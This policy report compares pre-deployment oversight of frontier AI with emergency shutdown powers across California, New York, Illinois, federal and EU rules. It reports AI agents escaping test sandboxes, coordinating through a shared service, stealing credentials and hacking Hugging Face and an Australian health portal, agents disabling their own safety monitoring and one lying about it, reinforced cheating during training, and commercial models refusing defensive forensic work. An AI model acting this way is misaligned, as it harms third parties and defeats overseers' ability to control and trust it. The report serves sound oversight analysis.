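# Mandatory oversight of frontier AI before deployment, compared with emergency shutdown orders

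## What pre-deployment oversight and emergency shutdown orders are

Pre-deployment oversight means someone other than the developer examines an AI model, and how the developer builds and uses it, before outsiders can use it. An emergency shutdown order is a government's instruction to restrict, suspend or stop a model because of a present or imminent danger. Both apply mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models at great expense. Legislators in the United States are now considering bills that contain one or both measures.

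### How a frontier model comes into use

Development starts with pretraining. The developer feeds huge amounts of text and other data through a neural network, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the network predicts the data well. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Lawmakers often use the amount of calculation to decide whom to regulate, because it can be counted. The July 2025 draft of California's SB 53, which later became law, covered developers who had used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, according to the official bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025).

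A freshly pretrained model continues text well but makes a poor assistant. In further training, the developer rewards good answers and completed tasks, teaches the model to refuse some requests, and often trains it to act as an agent, which carries out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. Even after this training, the model's abilities depend on how it is run. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the progress of the preceding months to developers using more computing power while a model runs, in addition to what they use in training. A test result therefore holds for the amount of computing power and the tools used in the test, and a user with more of either may be able to do more with the same model.

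An AI company's staff usually get a model before customers do, and use it to write code, run experiments and help design its successor. Whether this internal use counts as "deployment" depends on the bill. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 defined deploying as making a model available to a third party, excluding access for development or evaluation. A company could therefore run a model on its own systems indefinitely without deploying it, though the draft did require some disclosure about internal risks. The SAFE AI Act, a federal discussion draft, defines deployment more broadly. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would have government evaluators test models before both internal and external deployment. Recent events support the broader definition. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the California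 governor's office cited dozens of incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

Developers release a model in one of two ways. They can offer it as a hosted service, in which the weights stay on computers that the developer owns or rents and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can then watch for misuse, tighten safeguards, close accounts or withdraw the model. Alternatively, developers can publish the weights. Anyone can then download this open-weight model, run it privately and retrain it, including to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

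These stages overlap because developers test unfinished versions and keep changing a model after release, but a government can act on something different at each stage.

| Stage | What a government could require | What stopping the model involves |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | A written safety framework; proof that a shutdown would work | Not starting |
| Pretraining and further training | Inspections; tests of unfinished versions | Halting the computers and securing the saved weights |
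| Internal use | Risk assessments; incident reports; limits on using AI to build AI | Cutting off staff and the company's own agents |
| Hosted service | Tests or approval beforehand; incident reports afterwards | Closing access on the developer's servers |
| Downloadable weights | Tests or approval beforehand | Removing the download; existing copies keep working |

### Disclosure, oversight and approval

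A transparency requirement is a legal duty to tell the public or a regulator about a model's risks, tests, safeguards or incidents. It need not prevent a release. Under the July 2025 draft of SB 53, a developer releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk would have had to publish its reasons for doing so. Embarrassment or the fear of lawsuits may well deter a company from releasing such a model, but the draft gave no official the authority to block the release.

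Oversight adds an examiner, which may be a government body or an independent verification organisation, a private body that works under a government licence or certificate. One such government body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models. An examiner who reads only the company's documents learns only what the company chose to write down, so the serious proposals involve access to the model itself.

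Legislatures choose separately what follows from a bad finding. Under an approval requirement, a developer may not release a model until a regulator has agreed. Hashim and colleagues place the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, in this class and call it a licensing regime. A legislature can also let releases go ahead by default and give the regulator a power to block them. If a slow or understaffed regulator never responds, the developer can release the model under the second rule but not under the first.

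An emergency shutdown order shares that second default, because the model keeps running until officials act. Its conditions are also harder to meet in time, since officials have to learn of the danger, conclude that it is real, and reach a company that can address it, possibly within hours.

### The switch and the power to order its use

People use "kill switch" for two different things. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) used the phrase for the state's legal power to order a shutdown under California's latest proposals. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed two months earlier, used it for a feature of the model whose effectiveness an outside body would verify on an ongoing basis. The second usage is more helpful because it distinguishes the kill switch, which is the technical means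 of stopping a model or cutting off access to it, from the legal authority to order its use.

The technical ability to shut down a model and the legal authority to order a shutdown can exist separately. A company may have an effective kill switch but no legal duty to use it, while a government with broad powers may struggle to enforce an order once a model is running on thousands of private machines. In June 2026 the federal government used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, although no US law required the company to maintain a kill switch.

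California's 2024 bill SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, focused on the technical side of shutdown. Before a developer began to train a model above the bill's threshold, it had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which the bill defined as halting the training and every copy or derivative in the developer's control. The definition realistically excluded copies on other people's computers, so a developer that published its weights had no duty to be able to shut down the copies other people ran. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* explains, operators of large computing clusters also had to be able to shut down any resources that a customer was using to train an advanced model, so a halt to training did not depend on the developer alone.

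The recommendations that California published in November 2026 include both pre-deployment oversight and emergency shutdown orders. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and the state could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. The company would normally act first, with the state's order as a backstop.

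### Two meanings of "alternative"

Someone who proposes oversight as an alternative to shutdown orders may be making either of two claims, which need very different evidence. One is that good oversight makes the power to order a shutdown unnecessary, so a legislature can leave it out. The other is that with good oversight, the power will rarely be used.

A legislature that omitted the power to order a shutdown would have to believe that pre-deployment examination catches every danger that might justify an order, and that nothing important changes afterwards. Bommasani and colleagues, who favour disclosure and outside checks, reject the first belief: "Even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent 100% of substantial, adverse outcomes." They also noted new evidence that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them, so a test may understate what a model will do once deployed.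 Shutdown orders come late and cannot recall open weights, as defenders of relying on oversight alone can point out. These limits are a good reason to want oversight, but they don't show that a government can do without shutdown orders in cases where they would work.

The claim about rarity is more modest and easier to believe, because it requires only that examiners find a fair share of the dangers while they are still easy to fix. It also allows the two tools to support each other, since an inspector who has spent months with a model can check that its kill switch works and tell officials whether an alarm is serious. The main proposals of 2024 and 2026 fit this reading. SB 1047 combined safety duties with a shutdown capability, California's November recommendations combine outside testing with a shutdown power, and the SAFE AI Act combines testing with emergency halting orders.

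### From SB 1047 to the proposals of 2026

Besides a shutdown switch, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 required developers to write a safety and security protocol before training. Before release, they had to assess the model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to third-party audit. The bill also banned releasing or using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and it created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee the work.

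Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. He raised no objection in the message to the shutdown requirement, though *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts it among the bill's most controversial provisions. He did, however, write that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

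His point about small models is fair, and no law that sorts models by size has fully addressed it. His point about settings is less convincing now. A rule based on where customers use a model suits a hospital or a bank, but it does little when a model breaks out of its developer's test environment before it has any customers.

Newsom then asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead the study that became the California Report of June 2025. The report starts from the "evidence dilemma," a term from an earlier international report. Rules based on thin evidence may turn out useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. Bommasani and colleagues respond by proposing policies that produce evidence. They recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices and testing before release, that the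 law protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and that someone collect reports of harm once models are in use.

Bommasani and colleagues drew the case for outside checks largely from other industries. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, and energy companies documented climate risks internally while the public debated the issue without that knowledge. They concluded that policymakers should use an industry's expertise but have someone independent verify its claims, an approach they summed up as "trust but verify". They were careful not to accuse AI companies of having the same motives as the tobacco and energy companies.

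They endorsed no particular bill, and their eight principles don't include a shutdown power. They suggested that existing regulatory authority might often be enough to respond when reports reveal a serious problem, and that a review could find the gaps. That review matters a great deal because, although export controls did reach a frontier model in 2026, Congress wrote them for other purposes, and a state governor has no comparable power.

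SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, enacted the disclosure part of this programme. A committee amendment in July 2025 would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but not to have that ability. According to CSIS, lawmakers also added mandatory third-party audits that month but removed them before the final text. CSIS surveyed the field up to June 2026 and concluded that the kill switch had "lost traction", since none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained one.

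That was out of date by 18 September, when Newsom issued an executive order on AI. The order described AI agents defeating their developers' security protocols and hacking other companies, in some cases undetected for months, as well as apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI. *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026) singled out an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The order asked for advice on a kill switch, on placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories, and on widening the definition of incidents that companies must report. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) noted that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years before. The November recommendations followed from the order and add a power to cap the use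 of AI to design its own successors.

In early December 2026, US law on frontier models consists mostly of state disclosure rules. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January, New York has enacted a similar statute, and Illinois has approved one that also requires third-party evaluation. California has also passed laws on verification organisations and AI auditors, but its agencies have until May and December 2027 to set up the two schemes. Federal oversight is formally voluntary. Five leading developers have agreements with CAISI for testing before release, and the White House has said frontier developers should hire outside auditors by 31 December. But Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act are all still proposals. California's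 shutdown power is also still a proposal. Legislators can take it up when they return on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put it into law.

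## Which developers are covered and what they must disclose

New York and Illinois copied most of their definitions from California's SB 53, so the three states regulate nearly the same companies. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes this as an emerging common model for state law. Whether the main duties apply to a developer depends on the computing power used to develop its model and its revenue in the previous year.

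### Computing power and revenue

Under SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as multiplications). The total includes operations used for fine-tuning and other changes the developer makes after the original training run. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

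The European Union's AI Act has lower thresholds and no revenue test. According to CSIS, light duties such as technical documentation begin at 10^23 operations, and heavier ones on risk and security begin at 10^25. The EU's AI Office can also apply the heavier duties to a smaller model if it finds that the model poses a systemic risk.

Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models trained with more than 10^26 operations in May 2026 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more above 10^25. Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking ability had worried the White House a month earlier, was not among the three. The most likely explanation is missing data, since developers seldom publish how many operations they use in training. Outsiders therefore can't reliably tell which companies the state laws apply to. SB 53 requires California's Department of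 Technology to recommend updated definitions by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether people other than the developer could verify them. Only the legislature can adopt the recommendations.

One large advantage of using computing power as a test is that a developer can work out the total before training starts, and so knows its duties in advance. But computing power is only a stand-in for what a model can do, and engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. One example is distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate $5 million threshold for distilled models. Legislators removed it, and CSIS thinks they probably realised that some other technique would soon get around it.

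### The $100 million test

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), Congressman Ted Lieu's bill, applies to AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing US market price for cloud computing, as determined by the Secretary of Homeland Security. The bill mainly concerns shutdowns, but it also requires incident reporting.

To compare this with the other thresholds, we have to convert dollars into operations. Many developers have used Nvidia's H100 chip for training. We assume that it rents for $3.38 an hour, a typical price in August 2026, and performs 400 trillion useful operations per second in a large training run.

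- $100 million ÷ $3.38 = about 29.6 million chip-hours
- 400 trillion operations × 3,600 seconds = 1.44 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour
- 29.6 million × 1.44 × 10^18 = about 4.3 × 10^25 operations

On these assumptions, the threshold is a little over four times the EU's and less than half of California's, but it depends heavily on the price. In August, sellers listed H100s at prices from about $1.50 an hour on small marketplaces to $7.50 at Amazon. The lower price puts the threshold at 9.6 × 10^25 operations and the higher price puts it at 1.9 × 10^25. The Secretary's choice of price could therefore decide whether the bill applies to most of the models in the EU's heavier class or to very few of them.

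As computing gets cheaper, a model needs more computation to reach the dollar threshold. A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations would cost about $117 million to train at $3.38 an hour, and about $94 million if the price fell by a fifth. The bill does not fix the date of the "prevailing" price, so a model could drop out of coverage a year after release even though it is no safer. California's SB 53 sets its threshold in operations, so it will reach smaller companies as chips improve. Training a model with 10^26 operations costs about $235 million at $3.38 an hour, and half that if the price halves.

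California's drift seems better for a safety law, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is no less dangerous once it becomes cheap to build. That drift also brings in companies that are less able to afford the paperwork, which is a reason for the revenue test. Lieu's bill offers a partial remedy by requiring the Secretary to revise the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after, taking into account what the models can do and how developers make their weights available.

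### Companies that fall outside

A revenue test exempts companies that sell nothing yet from some disclosure requirements, even if they train frontier models. The usual example is Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that was working on advanced AI and had no product on sale as of summer 2026. If such a company trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, it would be a frontier developer under California's SB 53 but not a large one. The law would not require it to produce a safety framework or reports on internal use, or a release report as long as it released nothing.

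The company would still have to report critical safety incidents, but SB 53's fines apply only to large frontier developers. So do the fines in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text of the bill that became Illinois law. A well-funded laboratory with no customers could therefore ignore the reporting duty without risking a fine under any of the three. Lieu's bill would not cover the laboratory at all, since it applies only to companies that offer their technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. This is a gap in laws meant to address dangers to the public, because a model can escape from a company with no revenue as easily as from one with billions.

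Lieu's bill could also exclude some large companies, because it counts only revenue "from such technology," meaning the covered AI systems. It has no rule for dividing up the income from a product that is only partly AI. Meta might not be covered until it sells enough access to its models, and software companies that build other developers' models into their products might not be covered either. SB 53 counts all of a company's revenue, so Meta easily meets its revenue threshold through its advertising business.

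SB 53 also appears not to cover a company that downloads an open-weight model and retrains it, because the law defines a frontier developer by how much computing power the company itself used. The EU imposes light transparency duties on such companies, according to CSIS.

### What covered developers have to produce

Large frontier developers in California must write, publish and follow a safety framework. It must explain how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages dangers from using its models internally. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must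 involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A company could therefore loosen a safety threshold and release a model under the looser rule before publishing or explaining the change.

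Every frontier developer also has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. For smaller companies, the report covers little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can publish the report at the same time as the model, so nobody outside the company has a right to read it before release. The July 2025 draft included a duty to justify releasing a dangerous model, but the enacted list of disclosures omits it.

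Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a separate summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which they choose and report to the office. In New York, the regulator must agree to any alternative schedule.

New York's governor negotiated changes to the RAISE Act with legislators and signed the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois act takes effect on the same day, but some of its duties do not apply until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The three state laws all require the framework, the release report and the internal-use summaries, and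 differ mainly on the points below.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same | 10^25 operations, or selection by the AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
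| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline listed |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff who handle incident risk | None in the act | Similar to California, with stronger internal reporting | Separate EU directive |
| Outside examination | Optional, but developers disclose it | Optional, but developers disclose it | Annual audit from 2028 | Required under the code, with exceptions |
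| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Set under the AI Act |

Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) confirms both reporting deadlines for the act as signed. The fines look small, since $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that can owe it. Only the state attorney general can sue for the fines.

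The AI Act itself is brief about frontier models. CSIS lists four main duties: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing risk, reporting serious incidents, and cybersecurity. The details are in a voluntary code of practice. The code covers more kinds of harm than the state laws, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. Its deadlines for reporting incidents are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

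### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell officials what a company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the act. In court, if the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update employees who use it monthly on the investigation.

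These protections apply only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who happens to find a problem in another team's logs might not qualify, and neither might a contractor. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. "Illusion" is a little strong, since California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53. Those employees lack that protection when the danger they report breaks no rule, which is quite likely because SB 53 lets companies write most of the rules themselves.

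New York's legislators removed all whistleblower protection from the RAISE Act. CSIS called this a missed opportunity, which seems right, because such protection places little burden on developers and the act has few other ways to reveal what they fail to disclose.

### Who gets to read what

The public sees the framework and the release report. Researchers can compare one company's promises with another's, journalists can notice when a company drops a promise, and customers can decide whom to trust. None of them can sue under the New York or Illinois act, because both rule out private lawsuits.

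Regulators see more than the public does, because incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports go to state officials and are exempt from California's public records law. There are good reasons for the exemption, since a detailed account of how a model got past its safeguards could help someone repeat the attack. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports and can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the act gives it no power to stop a model or order a fix. The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks the rules.

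Vetted outsiders get the least information under the California and New York laws. These laws only require large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, so a developer can comply by reporting that none were. California's new schemes for certifying verifiers and registering auditors don't require developers to hire one. In Illinois, an auditor will check every year whether a large developer has followed its framework and the act's other requirements. The earlier Illinois text gave auditors the unredacted documents, but let companies make them read on the premises and forbid note-taking.

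SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Some redactions are clearly sensible. For example, a company that tested whether its model could help make a pathogen should not publish the successful prompts. But the same rule lets a company remove an embarrassing test score by calling the testing method a trade secret. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as the underlying concern allows, and keep the original for five years, but the law gives the Office of Emergency Services no express right to see it. An attorney general who already suspected a problem could probably get the original in a lawsuit, but the published version gives officials little basis for suspicion.

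A better arrangement would give the regulator the full document automatically and let companies redact only the public copy. The state already keeps incident reports confidential, so it has little basis to argue that it couldn't protect companies' secrets.

### Whether the rules catch real incidents

The incidents of 2026 are a fairly direct test of the reporting rules. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

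SB 53 would probably not have required a report of the break-in. The act defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm that has already happened: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with the weights, death or injury after a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Breaking into a stranger's database fits none of these categories unless the agent also deceived OpenAI. New York and Illinois use the same four categories, so their shorter deadlines would have made no difference.

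Even a report to California might not have helped Australia, because foreign governments are not among the bodies to which SB 53 lets officials forward a report. The act also does not require a developer to tell the victim. The EU's code would have worked better for a similar attack on a European health service, because it makes a serious cybersecurity breach reportable within five days even if nobody dies.

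SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. After OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The reporting rule has the wrong trigger because it doesn't cover a model breaking into another company, and changing the reporting deadline would not fix that.

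OpenAI has also published accounts of misbehaving agents voluntarily. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) put the total at 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The public has learned more from these accounts than from the incident reports required by SB 53, which are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary of those reports until 2027. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish and when, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 19 are nearly all of its cases or a small sample, and a competitor that published nothing would look safer.

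Two further cases come closer to the deception category. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 20 October OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. A regulator would want to know about this at once. SB 53 required a report only if the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the company is the first to judge whether it did. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. A developer could honestly hold that view and conclude that it had nothing to report.

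In all three states, the reporting deadline also runs from when the developer discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred. A company with weak monitoring therefore discovers and reports fewer incidents. Newsom's September order mentioned attacks that went undetected for months, and a deadline that runs from discovery cannot shorten that delay.

Lieu's bill covers a much wider range of incidents. It would require a report within 15 days when a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, alters safety restrictions without permission, or hides its actions from a monitoring system. The Medicare breach would very likely qualify. But the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and lawyers could dispute whether that covers an escape that begins inside a test. A clearer rule would make any unauthorised access to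 a system outside the developer's control reportable, wherever it began, and would require the developer to notify the system's owner as well as the state.

Sorting reports by seriousness after they arrive seems a smaller problem than never receiving them, even if a wide trigger brings officials many trivial ones. The 19 cases OpenAI has published voluntarily don't suggest an unmanageable number, although a legal duty would surely produce more.

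### Companies writing their own standards

SB 53 lets each company largely decide what goes in its safety framework. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company therefore complies even if it sets a high threshold for calling a model dangerous and then finds that its model falls below it.

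The penalties may even encourage developers to write vague frameworks. Because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, a precise promise carries much more legal risk than a promise to take "appropriate" measures. New York's drafters seem to have noticed this problem, since the RAISE Act requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California's act requires only a description of how they approach it.

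Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) also objected that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), Moses argues that companies' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats and omit important facts. Moses offers no systematic comparison to show that this happens consistently, but the Medicare breach shows that important facts can stay hidden for months.

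Defenders reply, as the California Report did, that disclosure produces the evidence for better rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes transparency as the information infrastructure for future policy. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* similarly favors disclosure over rigid technical requirements or approvals before release, because it leaves room to experiment and to build rules around demonstrated risks. Even this level of disclosure required a compulsory rule. Just before SB 53 took effect, CalMatters (2025) reported that only three of 13 AI companies in a recent Stanford study regularly carried out incident reports, and that average transparency scores had fallen over the year.

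The fullest assessment of the law so far is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. It calls SB 53 a critical first step that should not be the last. It recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also treats some basic matters as open questions for the state, namely which companies the policies should apply to, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. Several people involved, including the lead writer, had also worked on the California Report that proposed this approach, which gives some weight to their concession that the government may not get enough information about incidents.

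That concession also weakens the defenders' argument. Regulators can learn from disclosure only about the events that companies must disclose, and the Hugging Face attack, the most instructive event of the year, fell below the disclosure threshold. Even so, California has since moved towards tougher rules, as the defenders would hope.

The defenders also assume that somebody can turn evidence into standards. California's Department of Technology may only recommend new definitions, so any new duty needs another act of the legislature. New York gave more power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which can adopt rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting requirements, including on what developers must disclose after an incident. Large developers must file a statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state,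 and they pay the office's running costs. The office can't set a safety standard that a model must meet before release, but it could require every company to report the same tests in the same form, which would let regulators compare companies' standards.

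## Oversight during training and internal use

SB 53 and the laws that follow it tie their main public disclosures to the release of a model. But the model that did most of the damage in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release (OpenAI, 2026). A rule requiring tests before release would not have applied to it.

### The Hugging Face incident

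OpenAI measures how well its models can break into computer systems to decide which safeguards they need. It runs these tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep a model off the internet, and without some of the safeguards used in its commercial products, so that the results show the model's full ability. One test, ExploitGym, asks a model to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The tasks are very hard, and 198 of the 898 had never been answered correctly by an OpenAI model before the incident.

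According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in training, two months before the attack. On 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents on an internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes. Agents that were supposed to work alone started using the service as a message board, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this at about that time, but the leaders who later ran the security response did not know about the message board.

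On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised that the run did not need to be stopped, according to OpenAI's technical report. A week later the agents' traffic disabled the software service. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

Agents regained internet access the next day. They inferred that Hugging Face might host answers to their tasks and collected login credentials that its users had left exposed online. They combined these with previously unknown software flaws to enter its production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its dataset-processing workers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator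 access to a research cluster.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Tampering could have been far worse, because other organisations download and run those files.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. Its security system uses a language model to separate real threats from routine alerts, and a combination of signals exposed the attack. Staff then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. They had to use an open-weight model because the commercial models they tried first refused to process real attack data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. OpenAI linked it to the intrusion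 the next day and disclosed the connection on 21 July.

In that first disclosure, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. It did not describe the missed warnings of May and June until 26 August. OpenAI was still investigating in July and may not yet have pieced the warnings together, but for five weeks outsiders could not have known that staff had seen an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the run continue.

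OpenAI already had a tool that might have prevented the attack. Its monitors scan a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and they covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though this estimate benefits from hindsight because the company improved its monitoring after the attack. Even before the attack, however, an outsider could have asked which runs had no monitor.

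### What an overseer would check at each stage

Before a large training run, an overseer would read the training plan and inspect the run's security. The plan should state how much computing power the run will use, which tools the model will have, which monitors will watch it and who can stop it. The security review would cover both theft of the weights and escape by the model. OpenAI had tested its sandboxes, and an outside reviewer would probably have missed the unknown flaws too. But a reviewer could have noticed that many supposedly separate runs shared one service with its own internet connection, and asked what would happen if that service failed.

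During training, developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, which testers can examine while the run continues. They would look for dangerous abilities and for unwanted behaviour that the training is rewarding. OpenAI found afterwards that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common during a run that contributed to its prototype, and that the training had reinforced the cheating. A test of the finished model might reveal cheating, but tests of successive checkpoints also show when it began, which helps engineers find the cause. Overseers and developers would have to agree before the run which results would pause it, because both would be reluctant to write off weeks of expensive computing once it was under way.

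A risk assessment before internal use has to cover what the model could reach from inside the company. An employee's agent may have access to source code, passwords or the weights of other models, which a customer's agent normally would not. Assessors also have to test the model as staff will run it. When OpenAI repeated its cyber test with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some comparisons. Results from the customer version can therefore badly understate the risk of the version that researchers use.

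Once staff are using the model, the overseer's work resembles a security audit. An overseer can compare each agent's permissions with what its task requires, and sample activity logs, which the company should store where agents can't alter them. Incidents need the most attention, especially decisions to continue the activity involved. At OpenAI, someone used to have to make the case for stopping. The company has since changed its rule, and for the most severe alerts staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a clear improvement, and an overseer could test it with a drill, but OpenAI set the rule itself and can change it.

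### Reports, inspections and embedded evaluators

Periodic reports, such as California's internal-risk summaries, cost the least, but a company can report only what its managers know. An honest summary from OpenAI's security leaders in early July would have left out the message board because they did not know about it.

Outside review makes such reports more useful. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, checked the part of Anthropic's August risk report on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The reviewers had a private version of the report and much unpublished data. Someone with only the published version would have struggled to challenge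 Anthropic on that point.

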